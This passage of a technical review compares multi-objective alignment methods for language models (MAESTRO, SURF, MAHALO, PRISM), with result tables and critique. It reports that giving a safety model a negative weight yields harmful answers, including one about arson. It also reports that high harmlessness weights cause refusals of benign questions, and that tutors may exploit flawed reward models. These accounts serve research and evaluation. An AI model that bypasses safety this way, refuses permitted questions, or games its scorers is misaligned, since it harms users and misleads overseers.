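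*Which Preferences to Train On?* presents MAESTRO, a method that adjusts this distribution automatically. It regularly measures the model's weighted total at different settings, then trains more on settings where the total is low. A low total is a rough guide to where more training would help, because the total can also be low when the objectives conflict and no model could do much better. Comparing each total with the best achievable one would separate the two cases, but finding the best would require the training runs that the method is meant to avoid.

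### Mixing next-token scores

Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding also starts with one specialist model per objective, but it combines the models' predictions without changing their parameters. For each new token, every specialist computes the probability of every candidate. The method raises each probability to the power of the user's weight for that objective, multiplies the results for each candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest product. This is equivalent to adding up the models' weighted log-probabilities and picking the candidate with the highest total.

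The rule comes from the product form of the optimum for a weighted sum, but that formula applies to whole responses. Applying it one token at a time ignores disagreements that come later.

Suppose each tutoring specialist opens with "Look" 60% of the time and "Try" 40% of the time. After "Try", both always give the partial hint. After "Look", one pastes the loop 99% of the time and otherwise asks the bare question, while the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the two ways of mixing give:

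| Reply | First specialist | Second specialist | Product of whole replies | Mixed token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loop | 59.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% | 30% |
| Bare question | 0.6% | 59.4% | 11.5% | 30% |
| Partial hint | 40% | 40% | 77% | 40% |

The specialists agree about the first word, so mixing by token keeps "Look" at 60%. But each of the two replies that can follow is very unlikely under one of the specialists. The exact product accounts for this later disagreement and gives that opening a low probability. Always picking the most likely token is worse here, because the tutor would then never give the hint. Calculating the product exactly would require considering every possible continuation, which is impractical for long responses.

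The approximation still works well in some tests. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, Shi and colleagues report that their method achieved 12.8% more total reward than parameter averaging. On harmlessness and humour alone, however, it did worse than training a model for each setting.

The specialists can differ in size because they only need to share a set of tokens. In one experiment, the researchers mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter general models. Individually, the three models solved between 26.2% and 41.7% of coding problems. The mixture solved 45.1% with a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, but only 22.0% with equal weights.

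Every specialist has to run for every token, so three specialists take roughly three times the computation of one. MAHALO and PRISM instead keep the objectives separate inside a single model. Other methods, such as the one in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), guide one unchanged model with a token-level reward model for each objective. *MATO* (2026) points out that building these reward models for each new preference takes a lot of resources.

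### Why a weight of 0.6 may change nothing

A user who moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would reasonably expect about the same change as from 0.8 to 0.9. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, explain why this expectation is usually wrong. For single replies with two rewards and a KL penalty, they show that the policy's position on the front moves at a speed of

v(w) = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

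as the weight w changes. The variance is over the current policy's replies, and the position includes the KL penalty. The speed is high while the policy still divides its probability between replies that favour different objectives. Once it has settled on one kind of reply, the variance is small and further changes in the weight do little.

In the earlier example with a loop, a question and a hint, the variance at β = 0.1 is 0.84 when w = 0.5 and 0.008 when w = 0.9. A small change in the weight therefore moves the policy about 80 times as far at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.9.

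SURF corrects the spacing by choosing different weights:

1. Train a policy at each of several evenly spaced weights.
2. Measure the distance between neighbouring policies' scores, and add up these distances to estimate how far along the front each weight lies.
3. Choose new weights that should lie at equal distances along the front.
4. Continue training each policy with its new weight, and repeat.

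Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B with rewards for the quality and faithfulness of Reddit summaries. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring policies was 5.89 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 2.93, although the figure varied widely between batches of test prompts. A steadier measure of unevenness fell from 0.65 to 0.30. For rewarded soups, the ratio was 161.

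SURF still trains a policy for each weight, and the experiments covered only two objectives. But a company could use the same measurements to relabel the settings of an averaged or prompt-conditioned model. It would first have to choose a scale for each reward, because rescaling one changes which policies count as evenly spaced.

Another solution is to let people choose from finished policies instead of setting weights. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that this is easier, because people find it hard to translate what they want into weights. They train five policies together to cover as large a hypervolume as possible, which pushes the policies toward the Pareto front and away from each other. The policies share one model and differ only in the last layer, so they take little more memory than one. On harmlessness and humour, this method dominated Rewards-in-Context in all three setups, but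 on harmlessness and helpfulness it did so in only one.

### Comparing the methods

*Which Preferences to Train On?* has the most recent comparison, with all methods starting from LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows the resources used to train for harmlessness and helpfulness, then the hypervolume for three pairs of objectives (higher is better). Bone Soups is a version of rewarded soups whose experts train on unequal mixtures of the rewards. Panacea is a single model that takes the objectives' weights as numbers inside its added parameters.

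| Method | Models trained | GPU hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

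On the two assistant tasks, MAESTRO's lead is far larger than the variation between its five training runs, and its front matched or exceeded that of the 11 separately trained models. On summaries, it performed as well as Bone Soups. MAESTRO needs less training than the soups because it trains one model for one epoch, while they train two models.

The comparison also shows how much such results depend on the setup. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, Rewards-in-Context had beaten rewarded soups in earlier work, but here it did worse than rewarded soups on both assistant tasks. It fell further behind when the researchers scored the same responses with reward models not used in training. When they rebuilt MO-ODPO for LLaMA-2-7B, it produced almost the same responses at every setting, even after extra training. They attribute this to their setup, because the original study used a larger model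 and updated all its parameters. Developers usually find that their own method wins when they test it against others, so an independent comparison on a current model would be more informative.

### Which weights should users control?

Rame and colleagues argue that fixing the trade-offs before training leaves them to engineers and makes them less transparent. For many objectives, this is a good argument for user control. A programmer knows better than the company whether she has time for hints, and if she chooses badly, she is the person most affected and can change the setting back. But some objectives hardly need a setting. Helpfulness and correctness rarely conflicted in Tsoi and Dönmez's data, so few users would gain from being able to give up correctness. The user also isn't always the right person to choose. A school may want a minimum weight on later ability, because a pupil with homework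 due will be tempted to set it to zero.

Safety is different because other people may be harmed. Shi and colleagues show that a safety-trained model can be used to produce harmful text by giving it a negative weight. When they changed a helpful model's weight from 1 to 5 and a safe model's weight from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the mixture enthusiastically answered a question about arson. A company can block negative weights in its own product, but it can't stop people who have downloaded both models from using them.

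Setting a minimum weight on safety doesn't reliably limit unsafe answers either. Gupta and colleagues asked several models how to use a fake identity to get a job at a bank, with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The model trained with MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks, but the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning suggested making up qualifications. The researchers acknowledge that weights can guide the outcome but not guarantee it. Testing each specialist separately isn't enough, because a mixture can perform worse than every specialist in it, as the coding experiment showed.

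Setting the safety weight very high can make a model refuse harmless questions. In the experiments for *Which Preferences to Train On?*, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a different one penalised them. A user who raises the harmlessness weight therefore gets more of the behaviour the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

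These results support letting users control features such as length, tone and how much help the tutor offers, while enforcing safety outside the weighted sum. The company could check each response separately and reject any that fails, whatever weights the user has chosen. This check would also make mistakes, but users couldn't weaken it to get a more helpful answer. The company would also need to test the model's behaviour across the settings it allows. If there are 66 settings, it can test them all, but if users can choose any weights, it has to test a sample and limit users to the range the sample covers.

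## Keeping objectives separate inside one model

Averaging parameters and mixing next-token scores both require several separately trained specialists. MAHALO and PRISM need only one training run because they give each objective its own small part of a shared network. Both usually scored higher than methods that sum the rewards or losses. But most of the network still learns from the combined gradients, and MAHALO's weights give users little control. The clearest benefit in the MAHALO experiments comes from recording which objective each preference label refers to, which can also help a model with a single output layer.

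### Scoring the steps of an answer

MAHALO starts with process reward models, which developers use to create training pairs and later to guide the language model as it writes. Shen and colleagues build these reward models differently depending on how easily a step can be checked.

A maths solution has a known answer, so they sample five completions from each step t and train the process reward model to predict the average of

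rₜ + γ^(n−t) · z

Here rₜ is the score an existing maths model gives the step, z is 1 if the completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, n is the number of steps in the completed solution, and γ is 0.9. For a step that scores 0.9, with five steps remaining and three of the five completions right, the target is 0.9 + 0.59 · 0.6 ≈ 1.25.

No rule can check whether a maths explanation is engaging, so a language model judges it. The researchers sample eight completions from each step and label the step engaging if the judge approves more than four.

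Tutoring conversations are harder to complete because someone has to play the student. The data are 1,362 conversations of about eight turns each from Socratic Mind, a system that questions beginners about Python. Here GPT-4o labels each conversation as it stands, reading the tutor's last message and the student's next reply. For engagement, it judges whether the tutor's message makes the student more likely to do a concrete programming task immediately. This multi-turn reward has a very short horizon, so it can't show whether the student could write a similar loop alone a week later.

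Answers to general questions have no clear steps. The reward models for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness are Bradley-Terry models trained on complete responses and applied to unfinished ones.

### Several output layers on one network

A language model's last layer, or *head*, is a matrix that turns the network's hidden state h into a score for every possible next token. MAHALO gives each objective its own head Wᵢ, which starts as a slightly altered copy of the original. Head i produces the scores zᵢ = Wᵢᵀh. A user who sets weights w₁, …, wₙ gets

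w₁·z₁ + … + wₙ·zₙ = (w₁·W₁ + … + wₙ·Wₙ)ᵀh

Mixing the heads' scores is therefore the same as averaging their matrices, so rewarded soups and token-by-token mixing are the same method when the heads are last layers on a shared network. A developer can compute the averaged matrix once and generate text with the usual amount of computation. In their plain-language summary, Shen and colleagues describe the heads as "small goal-specific decision layers", but in Qwen2.5-7B each has about 545 million parameters, or 7% of the model. Five heads would add over two billion parameters during training.

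The training loss is

α₁·L₁(θ, W₁) + … + αₙ·Lₙ(θ, Wₙ)

where Lᵢ is the DPO loss on the pairs for objective i and θ stands for the shared network's parameters. Head i learns only from its own pairs. The shared network learns from α₁·∇L₁ + … + αₙ·∇Lₙ, which is an ordinary weighted sum with fixed weights. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that combining objectives in the hidden state does less harm than forcing them to agree on the probability of every token.

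A small example supports their argument. Suppose one number h in the hidden state distinguishes the programming tutor's pasted loop from its hint, and head i adds aᵢ·h to the log-odds of the loop. Being liked favours the loop, and later ability favours the hint. With one head and equal weights, the two losses push in opposite directions and cancel. With two heads, a₁ can become positive and a₂ negative. Both losses then fall as h grows, so both objectives train the shared network to represent the same distinction, even though they favour different replies.

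The conflict returns when a user mixes the heads. If a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = −0.1, equal weights give 0 · h, so the tutor favors neither option, just as before training. Separate heads let the model learn both preferences, but a single reply still can't satisfy both.

### Maths and tutoring

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths and tutoring, running each method three times. Single-head DPO pools the preference pairs for all objectives. MODPO also trains one head but keeps track of the objectives, and DPO soup averages separately trained models. The table shows the share of responses that met each standard.

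| Method | Maths, correct | Maths, engaging | Tutoring, accurate | Tutoring, engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1% | 50.1% | 65.6% | 32.2% |
| Single-head DPO | 72.5% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 44.6% |
| MODPO | 72.8% | 73.7% | 70.5% | 36.0% |
| DPO soup | 72.6% | 73.5% | | |
| MAHALO, accuracy head | 73.5% | 86.7% | 70.1% | 44.5% |
| MAHALO, engagement head | 72.7% | 88.4% | 69.5% | 44.8% |
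| MAHALO, heads mixed equally | 72.5% | 87.3% | 68.9% | 45.1% |

In maths, all the trained models are about equally accurate, but MAHALO's are far more engaging. MAHALO's accuracy head is almost as engaging as its engagement head, even though it never learned directly from the engagement pairs. Most of the gain in engagement must therefore come from the shared network, where MAHALO still adds up the losses. The gain may have come from separate heads helping the network learn better features, as in the example above, or from the way MAHALO balances its batches. Running the same training with the heads tied together would distinguish between these explanations.

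The similarity of the heads also limits what users can control. Across five settings of the weights, maths accuracy ranged from 71.9% to 73.5% and engagement from 86.4% to 88.4%. Accuracy was lowest with a weight of 0.25 on the accuracy head, below what either head achieved alone. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, although Shen and colleagues describe the results as smooth control with limited interference. The heads start out nearly identical and train for only about 210 updates, so they have little time to diverge.

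In tutoring, the equal mixture was 1.5 points less accurate than single-head DPO and 0.5 points more engaging. The engagement difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Tutoring is the domain closest to the programming tutor, and separate heads brought no clear improvement there over pooling the pairs.

### Helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness

For human values, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and scored its responses with their reward models. They also tested multi-objective PPO, which adds the three normalised rewards with equal weights.

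| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Single-head DPO | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| DPO soup | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| Multi-objective PPO | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| MAHALO, heads mixed equally | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

MAHALO beat both single-head DPO and MODPO on all three objectives. But MODPO, which combines the objectives into a single scalar, achieved about two thirds of MAHALO's gain over single-head DPO on honesty and truthfulness, so much of the improvement doesn't require separate heads.

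The equal mixture also beat each specialised head on that head's own objective, where the heads scored 0.631 for helpfulness, 0.352 for honesty and 0.229 for truthfulness. These objectives mostly agree, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.74, so each head can benefit from what the others have learned. Averaging may also cancel random errors in the heads. Training several heads on the same pooled pairs and averaging them would show how much of the gain comes from cancelling errors.

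The weighted sum may not have caused PPO's trade-off, in which helpfulness rose while the other two scores fell below their starting values. PPO's three scores add up to 1.11 and MAHALO's to 1.26. If the evaluation used the same scale as the normalised rewards, MAHALO found a better policy for the sum that PPO was trained to maximise. The problem would then be PPO's failure to find that policy rather than the choice of weights.

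The researchers also trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five heads, covering both maths objectives and all three human values. Every score rose, so the model can learn all five together without getting worse at any. Maths engagement went from 50.1% to 85.9% and accuracy from 71.1% to 72.5%, while helpfulness and honesty each gained only 0.006 and truthfulness 0.020. This is a weaker test of conflict than it may seem, because the maths and human-values pairs come from different prompts, and the comparison is with the untrained model, not with a single head trained on the same data.

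### Training on contradictory preferences

A harder test used 7,500 pairs in which one response was more helpful and the other more honest. The label followed helpfulness in some pairs and honesty in others. The scores before training and after supervised fine-tuning match those from the main experiment to four decimal places, so the researchers probably trained on the conflicting pairs and tested on the usual prompts.

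| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.555 | 0.300 |
| Single-head DPO | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| DPO soup | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| MODPO | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| MAHALO, helpfulness head | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| MAHALO, honesty head | 0.605 | 0.360 |
| MAHALO, heads mixed equally | 0.612 | 0.353 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the collapse of single-head DPO to contradictory signals in one set of parameters. Contradiction alone doesn't explain the collapse, because opposite labels that cancel should leave a model near its starting point, and this model became much worse on both objectives.

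One possible cause is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The gap can grow while both become less likely, and other responses gain the lost probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect is strongest when the network represents the two responses similarly.

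In the conflict test, each pair seems to have had only one label, so the labels didn't cancel exactly and the model could widen every gap separately. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that an update on one pair also affects similar responses in other pairs. A response preferred under one label may therefore lose probability when a similar response is rejected under another. Tracking the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses during training would show whether this happened here.

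The test is strong evidence against discarding the names of the criteria, but weak evidence that each criterion needs its own head. MODPO has only one head, yet it did about as well as MAHALO's equal mixture on helpfulness and only 0.014 worse on honesty. Its loss adjusts each label for the score difference on the other objective, so labels that seem to contradict each other when pooled become consistent evidence about one weighted total. DPO soup also avoids the collapse, by training on each objective separately.

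### Choosing the next step while writing

MAHALO's other part works on any model, with or without the extra heads. At each step of a response, it does the following:

1. Sample five possible continuations, each ending at a natural boundary such as a paragraph break or the end of a turn.
2. Score each with the process reward model for the chosen objective.
3. Keep the one with the highest score and continue from there.

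The model also keeps its internal state between steps instead of rereading the text it has written. On general questions, generating in steps without any guidance gave a helpfulness score of 0.575 when the model kept its state and 0.469 when it reread the text.

The next table shows how guidance affects the models before multi-head training. For maths accuracy, it uses the process reward model trained with the formula above.

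| Guided by | Maths, correct | Maths, engaging | Tutoring, accurate | Tutoring, engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.5% | 51.3% | 64.0% | 33.8% |
| Accuracy | 79.9% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 26.6% |
| Engagement | 70.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 46.6% |

Guidance raised maths accuracy by 11 points, far more than any of the training methods did. But it requires the model to write about five times as much text and a second model to score it. A developer with that much computing could instead sample five complete solutions and take a majority vote, so guidance should be judged by whether it is more accurate than that.

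Guiding the tutor by accuracy reduced its engagement by about a fifth. The instructions to the judges may have caused some of this conflict. The accuracy judge accepts a correct final answer even if the student only acknowledges it, but the engagement judge rejects a message that gives the full solution and leaves the student nothing to do.

On human values, guidance by the truthfulness model improved truthfulness less (0.330) than guidance by the honesty model (0.338). With the trained heads, the gap was wider, with scores of 0.363 for the truthfulness model and 0.411 for the honesty model. A model trained to score complete responses may poorly predict which unfinished response will end up truthful.

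Combining the trained heads with guidance gave the best balance in maths. With accuracy guidance, 80.0% of answers were correct and 85.5% were engaging. Surprisingly, engagement guidance lowered the trained model's engagement from 87.3% to 68.1%. Engagement reached 90.6% only when the researchers also told the model to use intuitive explanations and relatable examples. That instruction alone raised the original model's engagement from 51.3% to 70.1%, and adding guidance raised it to 90.3% without multi-head training. For a company that mainly wants engaging explanations, the prompt is a good first step.

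It is unclear whether combining the methods improves accuracy in tutoring. For the trained heads with accuracy guidance, the study reports an accuracy of 71.6% in its main results but 66.6% in its appendix. Accuracy without guidance is 68.9%, so the first figure would be an improvement and the second a decline.

### How far to trust the scores

Most of these results depend on models judging other models. The judge of maths engagement agreed with human labels 75.8% of the time. The process reward model trained on its judgements matched the judge's labels with 92.5% accuracy, but this does not measure agreement with people. If the two models' errors were independent, the process reward model would agree with people about 72% of the time.

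The tutoring labels are weaker. GPT-4o's judgements matched 66% of students' own ratings of their sessions on 80 test conversations, and the engagement model trained on its labels was 81% accurate. By the same calculation, that model would match students' ratings only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Process reward models both selected the training pairs for tutoring and scored the results, so a tutor that learned to exploit their mistakes would appear to improve.

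Human raters also found the equal mixture's maths answers more engaging, though their ratings suggest a smaller gain than the judge's scores do. Three people rated the original model's and the equal mixture's answers to 100 problems. By majority vote, the share of engaging answers rose from 64% to 87%, compared with 46% to 85% according to the original judge. All three saw an improvement, but their standards varied widely, with individual raters finding between 39% and 80% of the original model's answers engaging.

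GPT-4o also rated more answers as engaging after training, 96.8% compared with 84.2% before. This rise of 12.6 points is smaller than the original judge's 37 points, but GPT-4o's ratings started higher and had less room to rise. By both judges' ratings, training removed between 75% and 80% of the unengaging answers.

Shen and colleagues tested how well guidance tolerates errors by ignoring the process reward model's choice half the time and picking a continuation at random. They report that maths accuracy kept 94.9% of its value. But the benefit of step-score guidance over the unguided model fell by half, and the benefit for engagement fell by 59%. The test covers only random errors, which are easier to tolerate than a consistent preference for confident but wrong steps.

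Simulated students add another source of error to tutoring evaluations, because a language model writes the student's next reply. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such students against real maths conversations between tutors and middle-school pupils. A prompted GPT-4.1 chose the same kind of action as the real student, such as answering or asking for information, 50% of the time, compared with 68% for a much smaller model fine-tuned on real conversations. When the real student made a mistake, the prompted model made the same one only 2% of the time, and fine-tuning raised this to between 5% and 8%. Prompted students also gave too many correct answers and wrote too much.

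*StudentSim* (2026) describes similar findings from other studies, including teachers' complaints that simulated students are overly attentive. Such students will respond to a dull question as readily as to a good one, which could hide real differences between tutors. This may matter less in MAHALO's evaluation, because the judge is instructed to rely mainly on the tutor's message. But the result is then largely a rating of how the tutor writes, with little evidence about what students do next.

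### PRISM's positive and negative policies

PRISM, which Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, introduced in July, applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy that favours responses failing on any reward. The derivation starts from the usual KL-regularised objective, with a penalty ψ added for such failures. Writing μ for the reference policy and η for 1/β, the best policy is proportional to

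μ · exp(η·(α₁r₁ + … + αₙrₙ − γψ))

Here γ is the weight on the penalty (not a discount factor), and the weights must satisfy α₁ + … + αₙ − γ = 1. Under this condition, the expression splits into separate policies:

π ∝ π₁^(α₁) · … · πₙ^(αₙ) / π₋^γ

Each πₖ is the best policy for reward k alone, and π₋ is the best policy for ψ. This formula is the product of specialists from the discussion of weighted sums, divided by π₋, which specializes in failure. PRISM approximates it token by token, adding the positive policies' weighted scores and subtracting γ times the negative policy's score.

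The policies share one network and differ only in a *prefix*, a set of learned vectors that follows the prompt. For each new token, PRISM runs the network on one copy of the text per policy, mixes the scores, samples a token and adds it to every copy. A prefix can affect every layer, so PRISM's policies can differ in more ways than MAHALO's heads. But a developer can't average the prefixes into one equivalent model, so PRISM has to keep running the network on every copy.

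During training, the mixed policy writes the responses, and PRISM computes a GRPO advantage Aₖ for each reward. It then uses these values in the updates:

- σ(Aₖ) − c for positive policy k,
- c − (σ(A₁) · … · σ(Aₙ))^(1/n) for the negative policy.

Suppose the constant c is 0.5 and a tutor's reply has advantages of +1.5 for being liked and −1.5 for later ability. In training, the reply gets +0.32 for the first positive policy, −0.32 for the second and +0.11 for the negative one. Summing the advantages would have given 0, so the model would have learned nothing from the reply. However, the negative policy still combines the rewards into one number. The logarithm of the product is the average of log σ(Aₖ), which closely resembles the transformed sum that Wang and colleagues used as a logical "and".

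The positive policies all update the shared network, so their gradients can still conflict there, as in MAHALO. The negative policy updates only its own prefix. Training is also less separate from the user's later choice of weights than the derivation suggests. In theory, each policy is independent of the weights, but in practice the mixture that generates the training responses uses particular weights, which affect what every policy learns.

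### What PRISM gains and what it costs

Liang and colleagues trained three small models on multiple-choice science questions, with one reward for the right answer and one for the required format. The table compares PRISM with GDPO on two benchmarks.

| Model and method | ScienceQA, format | ScienceQA, correct | GPQA, format | GPQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GDPO | 80.4% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 28.4% |
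| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM | 95.3% | 69.9% | 81.3% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO | 99.9% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PRISM | 99.5% | 76.7% | 88.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GDPO | 99.8% | 82.8% | 85.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM | 99.0% | 84.1% | 88.2% | 31.9% |

The study's overall score averages format, accuracy and the share of answers that meet both standards. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM leads the best alternative by 17.8 points, mostly because the model learned the format, which it never used before training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reported lead is 8.0 points, but the GPQA average used to calculate it doesn't match the underlying figures. Recalculating that average gives a lead of about 2.6 points.

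On Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM leads the best alternative, a plain sum of rewards, by only 0.6 points. Its GPQA accuracy on that model is also two points below the untrained model's, a difference of about nine of the 448 questions.

In tool calling, PRISM raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard to 53.5%, compared with 52.1% for GDPO, but GDPO led by 0.2 points on a stricter measure. On helpfulness and harmlessness, PRISM scored highest on all three test sets, but it beat the best alternative on each measure by only 0.02 to 0.16 points.

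The most direct test of keeping the rewards separate replaced the positive policies with a single shared one. Accuracy on the tool-calling leaderboard fell from 53.5% to 52.6%, and the stricter measure fell from 36.2% to 34.4%. Removing the negative policy lowered leaderboard accuracy by 0.6 points. A small effect would be expected, since the negative policy's weight was only 0.05 in the tests of user control. If the policy gives one token ten times the probability of another, that weight changes their relative odds by only about 12%.

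Those tests gave one of three rewards a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.25. Increasing the weight on correctness, format or reasoning length improved the matching measure each time, but the other objectives could suffer. When a user asked for two cinema tickets, the model called the purchasing function if correctness had the largest weight, but looked up showtimes if format or length did.

PRISM hardly slowed generation. Qwen2.5-3B took 2.01 seconds per response with a single policy, 2.04 with PRISM and two rewards, and 2.12 with three. The copies run in parallel, which adds little time when the hardware has spare capacity. But computation grows with the number of copies, so three rewards take about four times as much as one policy. A company whose servers are already busy would probably have to pay for most of that extra computation.

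With three rewards, PRISM came close to its best performance after about 3,000 steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000. But PRISM generates each response with four copies of the text, so it can still use more computation in half as many steps.
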